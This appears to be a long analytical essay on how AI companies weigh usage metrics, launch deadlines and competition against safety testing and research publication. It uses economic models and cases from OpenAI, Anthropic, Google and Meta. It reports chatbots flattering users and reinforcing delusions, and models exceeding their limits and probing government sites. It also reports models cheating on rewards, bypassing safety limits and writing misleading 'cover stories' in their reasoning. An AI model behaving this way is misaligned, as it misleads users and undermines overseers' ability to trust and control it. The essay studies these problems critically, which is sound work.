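The squared terms mean that each extra unit of work on a task is harder than the last. The final term means that work on one task makes work on the other more costly, because the same tired people face the same deadline. The team keeps adding effort to each task until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

x + ½y = a

y + ½x = b

Solving these gives x = (4a − 2b)/3 and y = (4b − 2a)/3. We can raise the usage reward while holding the safety reward at 4, which might represent professional pride and the fear of a scandal.

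| Usage reward | Effort on usage | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| 6 | 5.33 | 1.33 |
| 8 | 8.00 | 0 |

Safety effort falls to zero even though nobody has cut the reward for it or told the team to neglect it. Once the team puts 8 units of effort into usage, the reward for even the first bit of safety work is only just enough to offset the added effort.

This result depends on the last term of the cost formula. Without it, the team would put 4 units into safety whatever the company paid for usage. If that term were negative, so that each kind of work made the other easier, raising the usage reward from 4 to 8 would increase safety effort from 8 to 10.67. Cutting a chatbot's factual errors, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. But making it less flattering would reduce usage if flattery brings people back.

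Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer may do better to weaken the reward for the task it can measure, or to give the tasks to different people. It can also try to measure the neglected task, as OpenAI did after the rollback. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that by OpenAI's own measurements, the share of sycophantic replies in targeted tests fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to under 6 per cent with GPT-5, released in August 2025. In early data from real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among subscribers. A company can train a model to do well on its own tests without fixing the underlying fault, but many users complained that GPT-5 was cold, so they had evidently noticed a change.

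An average can hide the topics where a problem is worst. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a 2026 study by Anthropic, which found sycophancy in 9 per cent of the conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality.

Dividing the work between teams didn't prevent OpenAI's problems with HH. The Model Behavior team was responsible for tone and did its job. The multitask model fits the people who built the update better than the people who tested it, because it doesn't cover cases where somebody does the neglected work well and a manager overrules them.

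It also assumes that the employer's measurements, though imprecise, are right on average. Random errors cancel out as data accumulates, but the error in the HH test wasn't random, because people tend to like flattery. Running the test on ten times as many users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

### When does a manager need advice?

In 1997, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published a model that deals with overruled advisers. They distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, the actual influence over it. In the model, a manager with formal authority and an adviser each try to find out which option is best. If the manager finds out, she chooses for herself. If only the adviser does, she accepts the adviser's recommendation, provided their interests are close enough that she prefers it to doing nothing.

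If the manager is informed with probability E and the adviser with probability e, the adviser decides the outcome with probability (1 − E)e, which measures the adviser's real authority. When expert testers know the answer 80 per cent of the time and the manager 20 per cent, the testers' real authority is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the manager's figure rises to 50 per cent, the testers' authority drops to 0.40, and at 90 per cent it is 0.08, because the manager seldom needs them even though they are as good at their work as before.

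This could be roughly what happened at OpenAI after 2023. Before managers had detailed usage data, they relied heavily on the taste of people like the Model Behavior staff, who over several years helped change ChatGPT's manner from cautious and robotic to warm and companionable. Once the company could measure how often users came back to each version, managers had their own way to judge the versions.

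In the full model, advisers also choose how hard to look for information, and they make less effort when they expect the manager to ignore them. If discouraged testers knew the answer only half the time, their influence over a well-informed manager would fall from 0.08 to 0.05. Aghion and Tirole therefore argue that managers sometimes gain by handing over a decision, or by being too busy to check everything.

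OpenAI's research on heavy users may be an example of this discouragement. Its safety researchers worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and a month-long study of 981 people, published in March 2025. The people who used the chatbot most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The safety researchers considered nudging people to take a break during very long sessions, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to press the product team. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. Their doubts about the evidence were reasonable, since lonely or unhappy people may simply use chatbots more. But a break reminder is easy to add, and OpenAI could have tried it on a small group of users. The company introduced one in August, after reports of serious harm.

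Aghion and Tirole's model has the same gap as Holmström and Milgrom's. In the model, an informed manager knows which option is best, so she loses nothing by ignoring her advisers. OpenAI's managers had misleading data that made them feel informed, and a manager in that position is least likely to ask for advice when she most needs it, because she believes she already knows the answer.

A/B tests are especially likely to mislead about harm that is rare or slow to appear. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test group of 10,000 would include about seven such users. If an update made all seven much worse, the average satisfaction score would hardly move. It might even rise, since people with delusions may well give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees with them. A short test also can't reveal a dependence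 that takes months to develop.

Ordinary users can misjudge flattery too. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford published in *Science* in March 2026. They gave 11 models from several companies real requests for advice about personal conflicts. People who answered the same requests took the writer's side 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 49 percentage points more often on average. In experiments with 2,405 people, participants who had one conversation with a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again. A product team that looked only at trust and return visits would have judged the flattering version the better product.

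### The case for listening to users

Product teams also have good reasons to care about usage. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT for purposes that no small group of testers could anticipate, and whether they come back is evidence of whether it helped. OpenAI makes this argument in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because it takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. It says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people got what they came for, and that a shorter visit is often a sign of success. It also says that since the GPT-4o episode it has changed how it uses feedback and is working on better measures of long-term usefulness.

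Testers' taste can also be wrong. They are few, they know the product unusually well, and they may dislike things that other people find helpful. Some of OpenAI's testers noticed a change in HH's style without recognising how serious it was. Model Behavior had spent years making ChatGPT warmer, so its taste may have contributed to the problem it later spotted. Users rather than experts forced OpenAI to withdraw HH, through public complaints, a form of user feedback that the A/B test hadn't captured.

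Another argument for following users' preferences is freedom of choice. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI staff argued over Replika, an app that used the company's technology to give people artificial friends. Some safety and policy researchers worried about users who became emotionally dependent on it, while other employees thought adults should be allowed to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually parted ways. Gretchen Krueger, one of the worried policy researchers, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to ChatGPT users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The argument from freedom is strongest when users know what they are choosing, but few of the people who liked HH's answers in a side-by-side test knew that the model would also encourage someone to give up medication.

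How much power testers should have depends on how often they and the A/B tests are wrong, and how much damage their mistakes do. Suppose OpenAI has 100 updates with good A/B results, but ten of them are actually bad, and testers judge any update correctly 80 per cent of the time. If managers always follow the A/B results, all ten bad updates reach the public. If testers have a veto, they stop eight of the bad updates but also 18 of the 90 good ones. The veto is worthwhile only if launching a bad update does more than 2.25 times as much damage as holding back a good one. That is almost certainly true of a change that could reinforce delusions across hundreds of millions of users, but it may not be true of a small change in style.

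A milder rule would make false alarms less disruptive. An objection from testers could trigger a week of targeted testing but could not stop the launch after that. For HH, a week might have been enough to write a crude sycophancy test and compare HH with older versions. Managers would still have made the final decision, but testers could have given them a measurement to consider alongside the usage figures.

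### The "Code Orange" and Andrea Vallone's exit

GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o for vulnerable users. A team of Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. But some users said they felt as if they had lost a friend.

In October 2025, two months before Altman's "code red", Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Four employees with access to the company's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

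This target is consistent with OpenAI's open statement in August that it tracked daily returns. Usage can also grow without flattery, since people might come back more often because ChatGPT is faster or better at finding information. But "5 per cent by the end of the year" is a precise goal with a deadline, and the four employees described no equally simple target for the safety of the least stable users. In Holmström and Milgrom's terms, OpenAI had raised the reward for usage. The same month, Altman announced that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would let ChatGPT act more like a friend again. Customers could then choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

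In August, OpenAI had also moved most of its Model Behavior team under Max Schwarzer, who led post-training, while the team's head, Joanne Jang, left to start a new group, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*. The move put the people who had objected to HH under the manager responsible for producing the next update, but it also put them close enough to catch a bad reward signal early.

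Andrea Vallone ran another of these groups, the model policy team, which worked out how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. She told colleagues in October that she was leaving. That month her team led a report on work with more than 170 mental health experts. In it, OpenAI said that a GPT-5 update had cut undesirable responses in such conversations by 65 to 80 per cent. Vallone joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

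Two people familiar with Vallone's exit said that OpenAI had given her an "impossible" mission, to protect the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT, according to The Irish Times. They may have meant that the rest of the company had reasons to encourage the attachment she was trying to reduce. But the mission may also have been impossible because the problem was so new. Vallone wrote on LinkedIn that the question of how models should respond to emotional over-reliance had "almost no established precedents". She didn't reply to either outlet, and Mark Chen's response in The Irish Times was about OpenAI's research in general. Her team's results also show that she wasn't powerless, so her exit is weak evidence that OpenAI blocked her work.

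### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

OpenAI has kept the testing part of its promise. In October 2025 it created new tests for emotional reliance and mental health, and it has published results from such tests with later models. It is harder to tell whether a bad result can stop a popular update, but two launches in 2026 give some idea.

In May, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reported that the new default model did significantly worse than its predecessor on two tests of forbidden content. The share of acceptable responses fell from 0.867 to 0.703 for gore and from 0.857 to 0.806 for sexual content. The emotional reliance score also fell, but the drop wasn't statistically significant. OpenAI launched the model, citing an additional filter for sexual material and extra protection for users under 18.

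The launch in August is closer to the GPT-4o case. OpenAI tested the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in long conversations with simulated users who tried to get it to break the company's rules on self-harm. The share of responses that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 per cent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the increase was statistically significant. But the company hadn't seen an increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users, so it launched the model.

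That decision has a better defence than the one in April 2025. The online trial looked for harmful responses, whereas the published reasons for launching HH were that users liked it. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult and don't represent normal use. GPT-5.6 Sol also made about 60 per cent fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, and it did better on the self-harm test than the 0.839 that model scored at its launch in May. Still, OpenAI had promised to block launches over bad indirect measurements even when online results looked good, and here it launched despite a bad one. A limited online trial is also most likely to miss rare harm. In May OpenAI said it would investigate why its offline tests and online trials disagreed, and in August it said so again in the same words.

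Neither launch is an exact test of the promise. OpenAI never said it would stop a release over every decline, and self-harm was already a safety category before HH. The contents page of the August document lists sections on hallucination, health and mental health, but none on sycophancy. OpenAI may run sycophancy tests without publishing them.

OpenAI has given tests more power in other areas. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model before the company's own staff use it widely. These evaluations came after the Hugging Face break-in and address the danger of a model acting outside its permitted limits, which is a very different problem from flattery. OpenAI's board has also delayed models. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company's restructuring, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, chair of the board's safety committee,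 that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. Those delays could equally have been about cyberattacks, biological weapons or how a model treats its users. Better evidence that expert testers can overrule usage figures would be an update that did well in A/B tests but that OpenAI held back because its testers thought it felt off.

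## Why do launch dates cut into safety testing?

A test can stop a launch only if testers finish it in time. Testing comes near the end of a model's development, so if leaders have already fixed a launch date, any earlier delay leaves less time for tests.

### The chatbot launches of 2023

After ChatGPT's success, Microsoft and Google released their own chatbots within weeks of each other. In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group access to one in its Bing search engine. Within days it had produced insults and a declaration of love to a New York Times columnist. Microsoft then capped conversations at five exchanges, saying that very long chats could confuse the model. It also said it couldn't develop such a product in the laboratory alone.

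Google released its chatbot, Bard, in March 2023. Bloomberg reported the following month that staff who reviewed Bard's risks had judged it not ready, and that Jen Gennai, who led their team, had overruled them. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards. Google restricted access at first, which reduced the harm that a bad launch could do.

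### One week for GPT-4o

The best-documented case of shortened testing is OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024. The company had recently adopted a protocol for testing whether a model could help cause a catastrophe, and this was its first major chance to use it. Three people told the Washington Post, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, that safety staff felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before the tests began, and testers completed them in a single week.

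The party is weak evidence, since a company can cancel a party. An anonymous member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave a more useful account. He had seen in April that time would be tight and had agreed with leaders including Mira Murati that OpenAI would fall back on an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the tests found anything alarming. The team also rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.

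The fallback plan was a good idea because it let the testers reject the new version without asking anyone to move the date. But the team had to warn the Safety Advisory Group that its members would have little time to study the results. The team member said a week was enough to complete the tests, but that afterwards "we said, 'Let's not do it again.'"

OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She added that it had held back some multimedia features for more safety work and would allow more time in future. Staff had expected GPT-4o to pass, so the rush probably didn't lead OpenAI to release a dangerous model. Many staff were dismayed because the company had treated its new protocol as an afterthought. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left that February, described a wider pattern of "rushed and not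 very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates.

### From months to days

Less than a year later, the Financial Times reported that testing times had fallen further. City AM's summary, *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, says that evaluators now got days to test a new model, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called this reckless, and some researchers said that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Other outlets, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), repeated the Financial Times's findings without confirming them.

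OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety, using automated tools and tests on nearly final versions of its models. This defence is reasonable up to a point, because software can run in hours a set of questions that would take people weeks, and many releases in 2025 were much smaller steps than GPT-4. But automated tests cover only what somebody has already thought to measure. Two weeks after the report, OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update that flattered users, a defect it had no test for. Tests on a nearly final version can also miss faults that the last round of training introduces.

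According to Georgetown Law, OpenAI launched Deep Research in February of that year and GPT-4.1 in April without first publishing a safety report on either. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and didn't need a separate report. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the testing before customers start using the product, though the tests themselves may have been done on time.

Testers who want more time often have to persuade the same people who chose the launch date. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations.

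### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic began to delay work earlier, during training. The Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents disclosed that summer had shown that a model could do damage long before launch. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, blamed the companies for "moving so fast that they are not taking the time to do things well" (*They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

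OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Then, on 18 August, it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research".

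Four days earlier, Anthropic had said it didn't need to pause, arguing that the safeguards in a 186-page report would prevent the behaviour that might otherwise require it to (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Both companies were preparing to go public. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost even more researchers without a pause. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, had recently left, as had several other people who had led safety or ethics work. If Freedman is right, pausing may have had some commercial value too, because a company needs its researchers to build the next model.

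The delay to Astra was short. OpenAI had launched it by 11 September, and demand was so heavy that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

Later that month OpenAI stopped training its latest models again, after finding more cases of its models going beyond their instructions or limits. In a statement reported by Condon (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to have to pause again. The restart therefore depended on OpenAI's own confidence, which outsiders can't easily check.

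Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November, in an essay by Dario Amodei. The company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he had also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

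Moving 100 people was a real sacrifice, and Anthropic made it within weeks of a share sale that raised $81 billion. But a delay before pretraining is easier to bear than one just before a launch, because customers aren't waiting for a model that has no release date, and the models already on sale keep earning money. This delay doesn't show whether Anthropic would hold back a finished model that its rivals were about to beat.

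### Models that staff don't want to release

Six days before Amodei's essay, Mills published the Axios report on employees who doubted that their companies' strongest internal models could ever be released safely. Her sources complained about executives but also gave technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, which can include bypassing safety limits. Researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models now show less of it and sometimes produce a misleading "cover story" instead.

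Some people at the companies therefore want to keep future models for internal use only. Several employees told Mills that executives were out of touch with how serious the risks had become. But the executives have described similar risks in public, and in September Anthropic's alignment lead quoted Amodei's warning that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The employees doubt whether their leaders will act on such warnings when doing so costs money.

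These fears make the problem harder than it was in 2024. The GPT-4o testers wanted more time for tests they trusted, but some researchers now doubt the tests themselves. *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) quotes Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote in September that models were becoming so aware of their situation that they would "increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". If he is right, an extra month of the same tests could make a company more confident without making its model any safer.

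### Who pays for a delay?

A company can care about safety and still test for less time than the public would want, because it bears all the losses from a delay but only part of the harm from a disaster.

Suppose that delaying a launch by four weeks for extra safety tests would cost a company $40 million in lost profit. The tests have a 5 per cent chance of catching a flaw that would otherwise do $2 billion of harm, and the company would bear a tenth of that harm through lawsuits and lost customers. The tests would therefore save the company an expected $10 million (5 per cent of $200 million), which is less than the delay would cost, so it launches without them. They would save society as a whole an expected $100 million (5 per cent of $2 billion), which is more than the delay would cost. The company would have a financial reason to wait only if it had to bear at least 40 per cent of the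 harm.

This doesn't mean that society would want endless testing. The first week of tests usually finds more than the fourth. If each week costs $10 million, the figures might look like this:

| Extra week | Chance of catching the flaw | Expected saving for society | Expected saving for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3% | $60 million | $6 million |
| Second | 1% | $20 million | $2 million |
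| Third | 0.6% | $12 million | $1.2 million |
| Fourth | 0.4% | $8 million | $0.8 million |

Society would stop after the third week, while the company wouldn't start.

Competition widens the gap. If a rival launches during the four weeks and takes some of the company's customers, the delay might cost the company $120 million instead of $40 million. Most of the extra $80 million goes to the rival, so it isn't a loss to society. But the company would now ship without waiting for the tests even if it had to pay for all the harm, because the tests would save it only $100 million.

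The example leaves out what customers lose by waiting for a better model, and some of the lost sales may only be postponed. The 5 per cent chance of catching the flaw is the hardest figure to estimate, and the one that Selsam's warning affects most. If models can fool the tests, it might fall to 1 per cent. Society's expected saving would then be $20 million, and even a company that cared only about the public would skip the tests, although the model would be just as dangerous as before. Such a company would gain more by improving the tests than by running them for longer.

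The incidents of 2026 probably raised the share of harm that companies expect to bear. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI it might have broken the law, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and OpenAI's own research was delayed by weeks. That may help explain why the company paused in August, even though in 2024 it hadn't found time for a second week of tests.

### When rivals are close behind

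Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled this kind of competition in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has some level of ability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. A team's progress is its ability minus s, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the most progress wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

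A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose that the teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead of the next team by d. To overtake the leader, the second team has to cut its safety to just below s − d, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − d. If it accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s. It therefore accepts defeat as long as s is no greater than d/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than that. The chance of disaster is whatever remains:

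| Leader's advantage | Disaster when e = 1 | Disaster when e = 0.5 | Disaster when e = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |

The percentages show that a leader can take more precautions when it is further ahead and when its rivals mind losing less, but they aren't forecasts, since nobody knows how to measure d or e for a real company. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because they tend to reduce the gap between the top two. If abilities fall at random between 0 and 1, that gap averages a third with two teams and a sixth with five. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can take greater risks when they know more about each other's abilities. A leader that learns a rival is just behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

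Today's developers have small leads. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. It is, but a leader could lose six weeks and still be ahead, so the delay doesn't show whether Anthropic would give up first place for safety.

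Enmity is harder to judge. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which implies high enmity (e) towards Chinese developers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, so they presumably didn't want OpenAI to win either.

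The winner-take-all assumption fits less well. Several companies sell similar AI models, and a company that launches a month late loses some customers but stays in business. The assumption might fit better if one company automated AI research first and kept pulling further ahead. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, but OpenAI lost weeks of research in 2026 partly because its precautions had been too weak.

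Real companies can also respond to their rivals' safety decisions or try to slow down together. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Sam Altman told staff in September 2026 that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, though Siddiqui notes that agreement could be difficult. According to a report summarised by Fudan University, companies would want such an agreement because a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without making the world much safer.

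Governments could enforce an agreement that companies can't enforce on their own. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on what models can do, and Amodei wants the law to block training or release when a model passes certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. But President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

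### Is testing before launch overrated?

Rohin Shah, who leads the Google DeepMind team working on the safety of very advanced AI, thinks people who worry about AI put too much emphasis on testing before launch. He argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that companies keep launch schedules as short as possible, which puts the designers of pre-launch tests under pressure to make them fast. Safety staff have only a limited ability to push back. The same people might build better tests if no launch depended on them.

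Shah's alternative relies on steady progress and a safety buffer. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 80 points on some test, the company sets its warning threshold at 60, and models gain no more than 10 points a month. A model that scored 55 a month ago can't have passed 65, which is still below the danger level, so the company can launch it without a new test. With this approach, the GPT-4o testers would have avoided their frantic week of testing.

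The argument fails if progress jumps. A gain of 30 points in a month would take the same model from 55 to 85, past both the alarm and the danger point. Shah thought such a jump was unlikely, although he expected AI to speed up its own development eventually. Less than a year later, Mills reported that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. Companies could respond by testing more often and leaving a bigger buffer, neither of which would tie the tests to launch dates.

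Shah makes an exception for a model's tendency to behave badly, which he says could change a lot between versions because small changes in post-training can have large effects. Google DeepMind therefore checks before every launch whether a model will, for example, help someone write a suicide note, and it won't launch the model if the results are bad enough. The flattering GPT-4o update had a fault of this kind, so even on Shah's view OpenAI should have tested for it before launch.

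Real use also reveals faults that no reasonable amount of testing would find. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of producing it. A service with a million conversations a day will produce it about ten times daily. Releasing a model to a small group first lets a company find some of these faults while few people are exposed. This works well for faults the company can correct, but the company can't take back dangerous instructions once the model has given them to someone.

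Shah also objects that a misaligned model may be more dangerous inside the company, where it has more permissions, than in customers' hands. Tests before a public launch come too late to prevent that. The incidents of 2026 support his objection, since they happened during the companies' own testing. They also show that testing carries its own risks. Zack Korman, who runs an AI cybersecurity company, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the incidents showed "how little care" had gone into designing and securing the tests. Longer testing with the same poor security would have given the models more chances to get out.

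Anthropic made a related point in its reply to Mills, saying that its responsibility "starts in training" and covers its own use of models as well as their release. Holding back a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but the company's staff can still use it for months to write code and do research, and few outsiders can examine it. When Shah's team surveyed Google DeepMind's researchers about what had changed their minds on safety, the researchers, with perhaps one exception, named some advance in what models could do, such as GPT-4, which anyone could try. If companies keep their strongest models to themselves, the public will have to rely on what the companies choose to publish about them.

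## Why do companies hold back their own researchers' findings?

Much of what the public knows about the risks of AI comes from researchers at companies that sell it. Those companies decide what their researchers may study and which results they may publish. The best-known dispute over that power took place at Google, two years before ChatGPT was released.

### Google's Ethical AI team

In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell led Ethical AI, a small group in Google's research division that studied how AI can harm people. That autumn they and several others, including the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. It argued that ever larger language models use a lot of energy, learn prejudices from collections of text too big to check, and produce fluent writing that people mistake for understanding. Google was already using such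 a model in its search engine.

Google first approved the paper for submission to a conference, but in November told Gebru to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said she would agree on a date to leave if the company wouldn't meet her conditions. On 2 December Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately, citing an angry email she had sent to colleagues. Gebru says she hadn't resigned and that Google fired her.

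Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper went to reviewers a day before its deadline, when they needed two weeks. He also said it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google seldom enforced the two-week rule. Dean's scientific objection was reasonable, since a survey of the problems with large models ought to mention ways of reducing them. But reviewers often make such comments, and authors usually respond by adding a few paragraphs.

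Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. According to press reports, she had been searching her emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Both accounts could be true, and a company can have good reason to forbid copying files whatever the employee's motive. Her dismissal is therefore weaker evidence of suppression than the order to withdraw the paper.

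The paper passed the conference's peer review and came out in March 2021. By then it was famous, largely because Google had tried to stop it. Reuters had also reported that Google was giving papers on sensitive topics an extra review, and that a manager had told researchers to "strike a positive tone" in one of them.

### Google DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The rules particularly affected work that could reveal valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in products. The newspaper's sources, seven current and former DeepMind scientists, said the aim was to protect the company's lead, according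 to *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (The Next Web, 2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to research elsewhere.

Nicholas Carlini, who finds security flaws in AI models, had complained under his own name a month earlier. He left his laboratory after seven years because getting papers approved had become much more difficult. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) says he had published only because he was willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". He praised his immediate managers and blamed the laboratory's leaders, but he kept the details private, so readers can't judge any particular refusal. Few researchers are well enough known to ignore the rules as he did, and OpenAI's dismissal of some of its researchers in October 2026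 may have made others more cautious.

Restrictions on publishing can lead staff to leave. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical workers, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter rules. But staff also mentioned low morale, large cash offers and the chance to own shares in rivals before those companies went public. OpenAI faced complaints about publication too, yet it hired 5.7 people for every one who left in 2025.

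### OpenAI's economists

Those complaints came from the team that studied how AI affects jobs and the economy. According to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become hesitant to publish findings about AI's economic harm, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. One was that of Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and now works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm".

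OpenAI said it had only widened the team's scope. Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, wrote in a memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on "hard subjects" (Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth*). A company that expects its products to put people out of work arguably should do more than write papers about it. But requiring researchers to have a solution before they publish a problem would delay the most worrying findings longest, because those problems are the hardest to solve.

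OpenAI has published some unflattering research, including its study linking heavy use of ChatGPT to worse outcomes. The company might fix that problem by changing the product, whereas a forecast of mass unemployment would concern the business itself and might lead politicians to restrict it.

### Meta and Project Mercury

Lawsuits have revealed far more about how Meta treated its research on Facebook and Instagram. These are social networks, not chatbots, but Meta's researchers faced a similar problem when their findings threatened the company's main products.

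In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, an experiment to test the effects of giving up Facebook and Instagram. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others. *Meta buried 'causal' evidence of social media harm, US court filings allege* (Horwitz, 2025) reports that lawyers for American school districts claim Meta then called off further work. Internally, the company blamed the result on the "existing media narrative" about it, but staff privately told Nick Clegg, then its head of global public policy, that the conclusions were valid. The lawyers' filing also alleges that Meta later told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

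Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and accused the lawyers of quoting selectively. The underlying documents weren't public when Horwitz wrote. The method did have a weakness, because participants knew they had left Facebook, and those who had read that it was harmful might have expected to feel better. But Hunt Allcott and colleagues published a four-week experiment with the same weakness in 2020, and found a small improvement in well-being. Other researchers could debate that result, which they couldn't do with Meta's.

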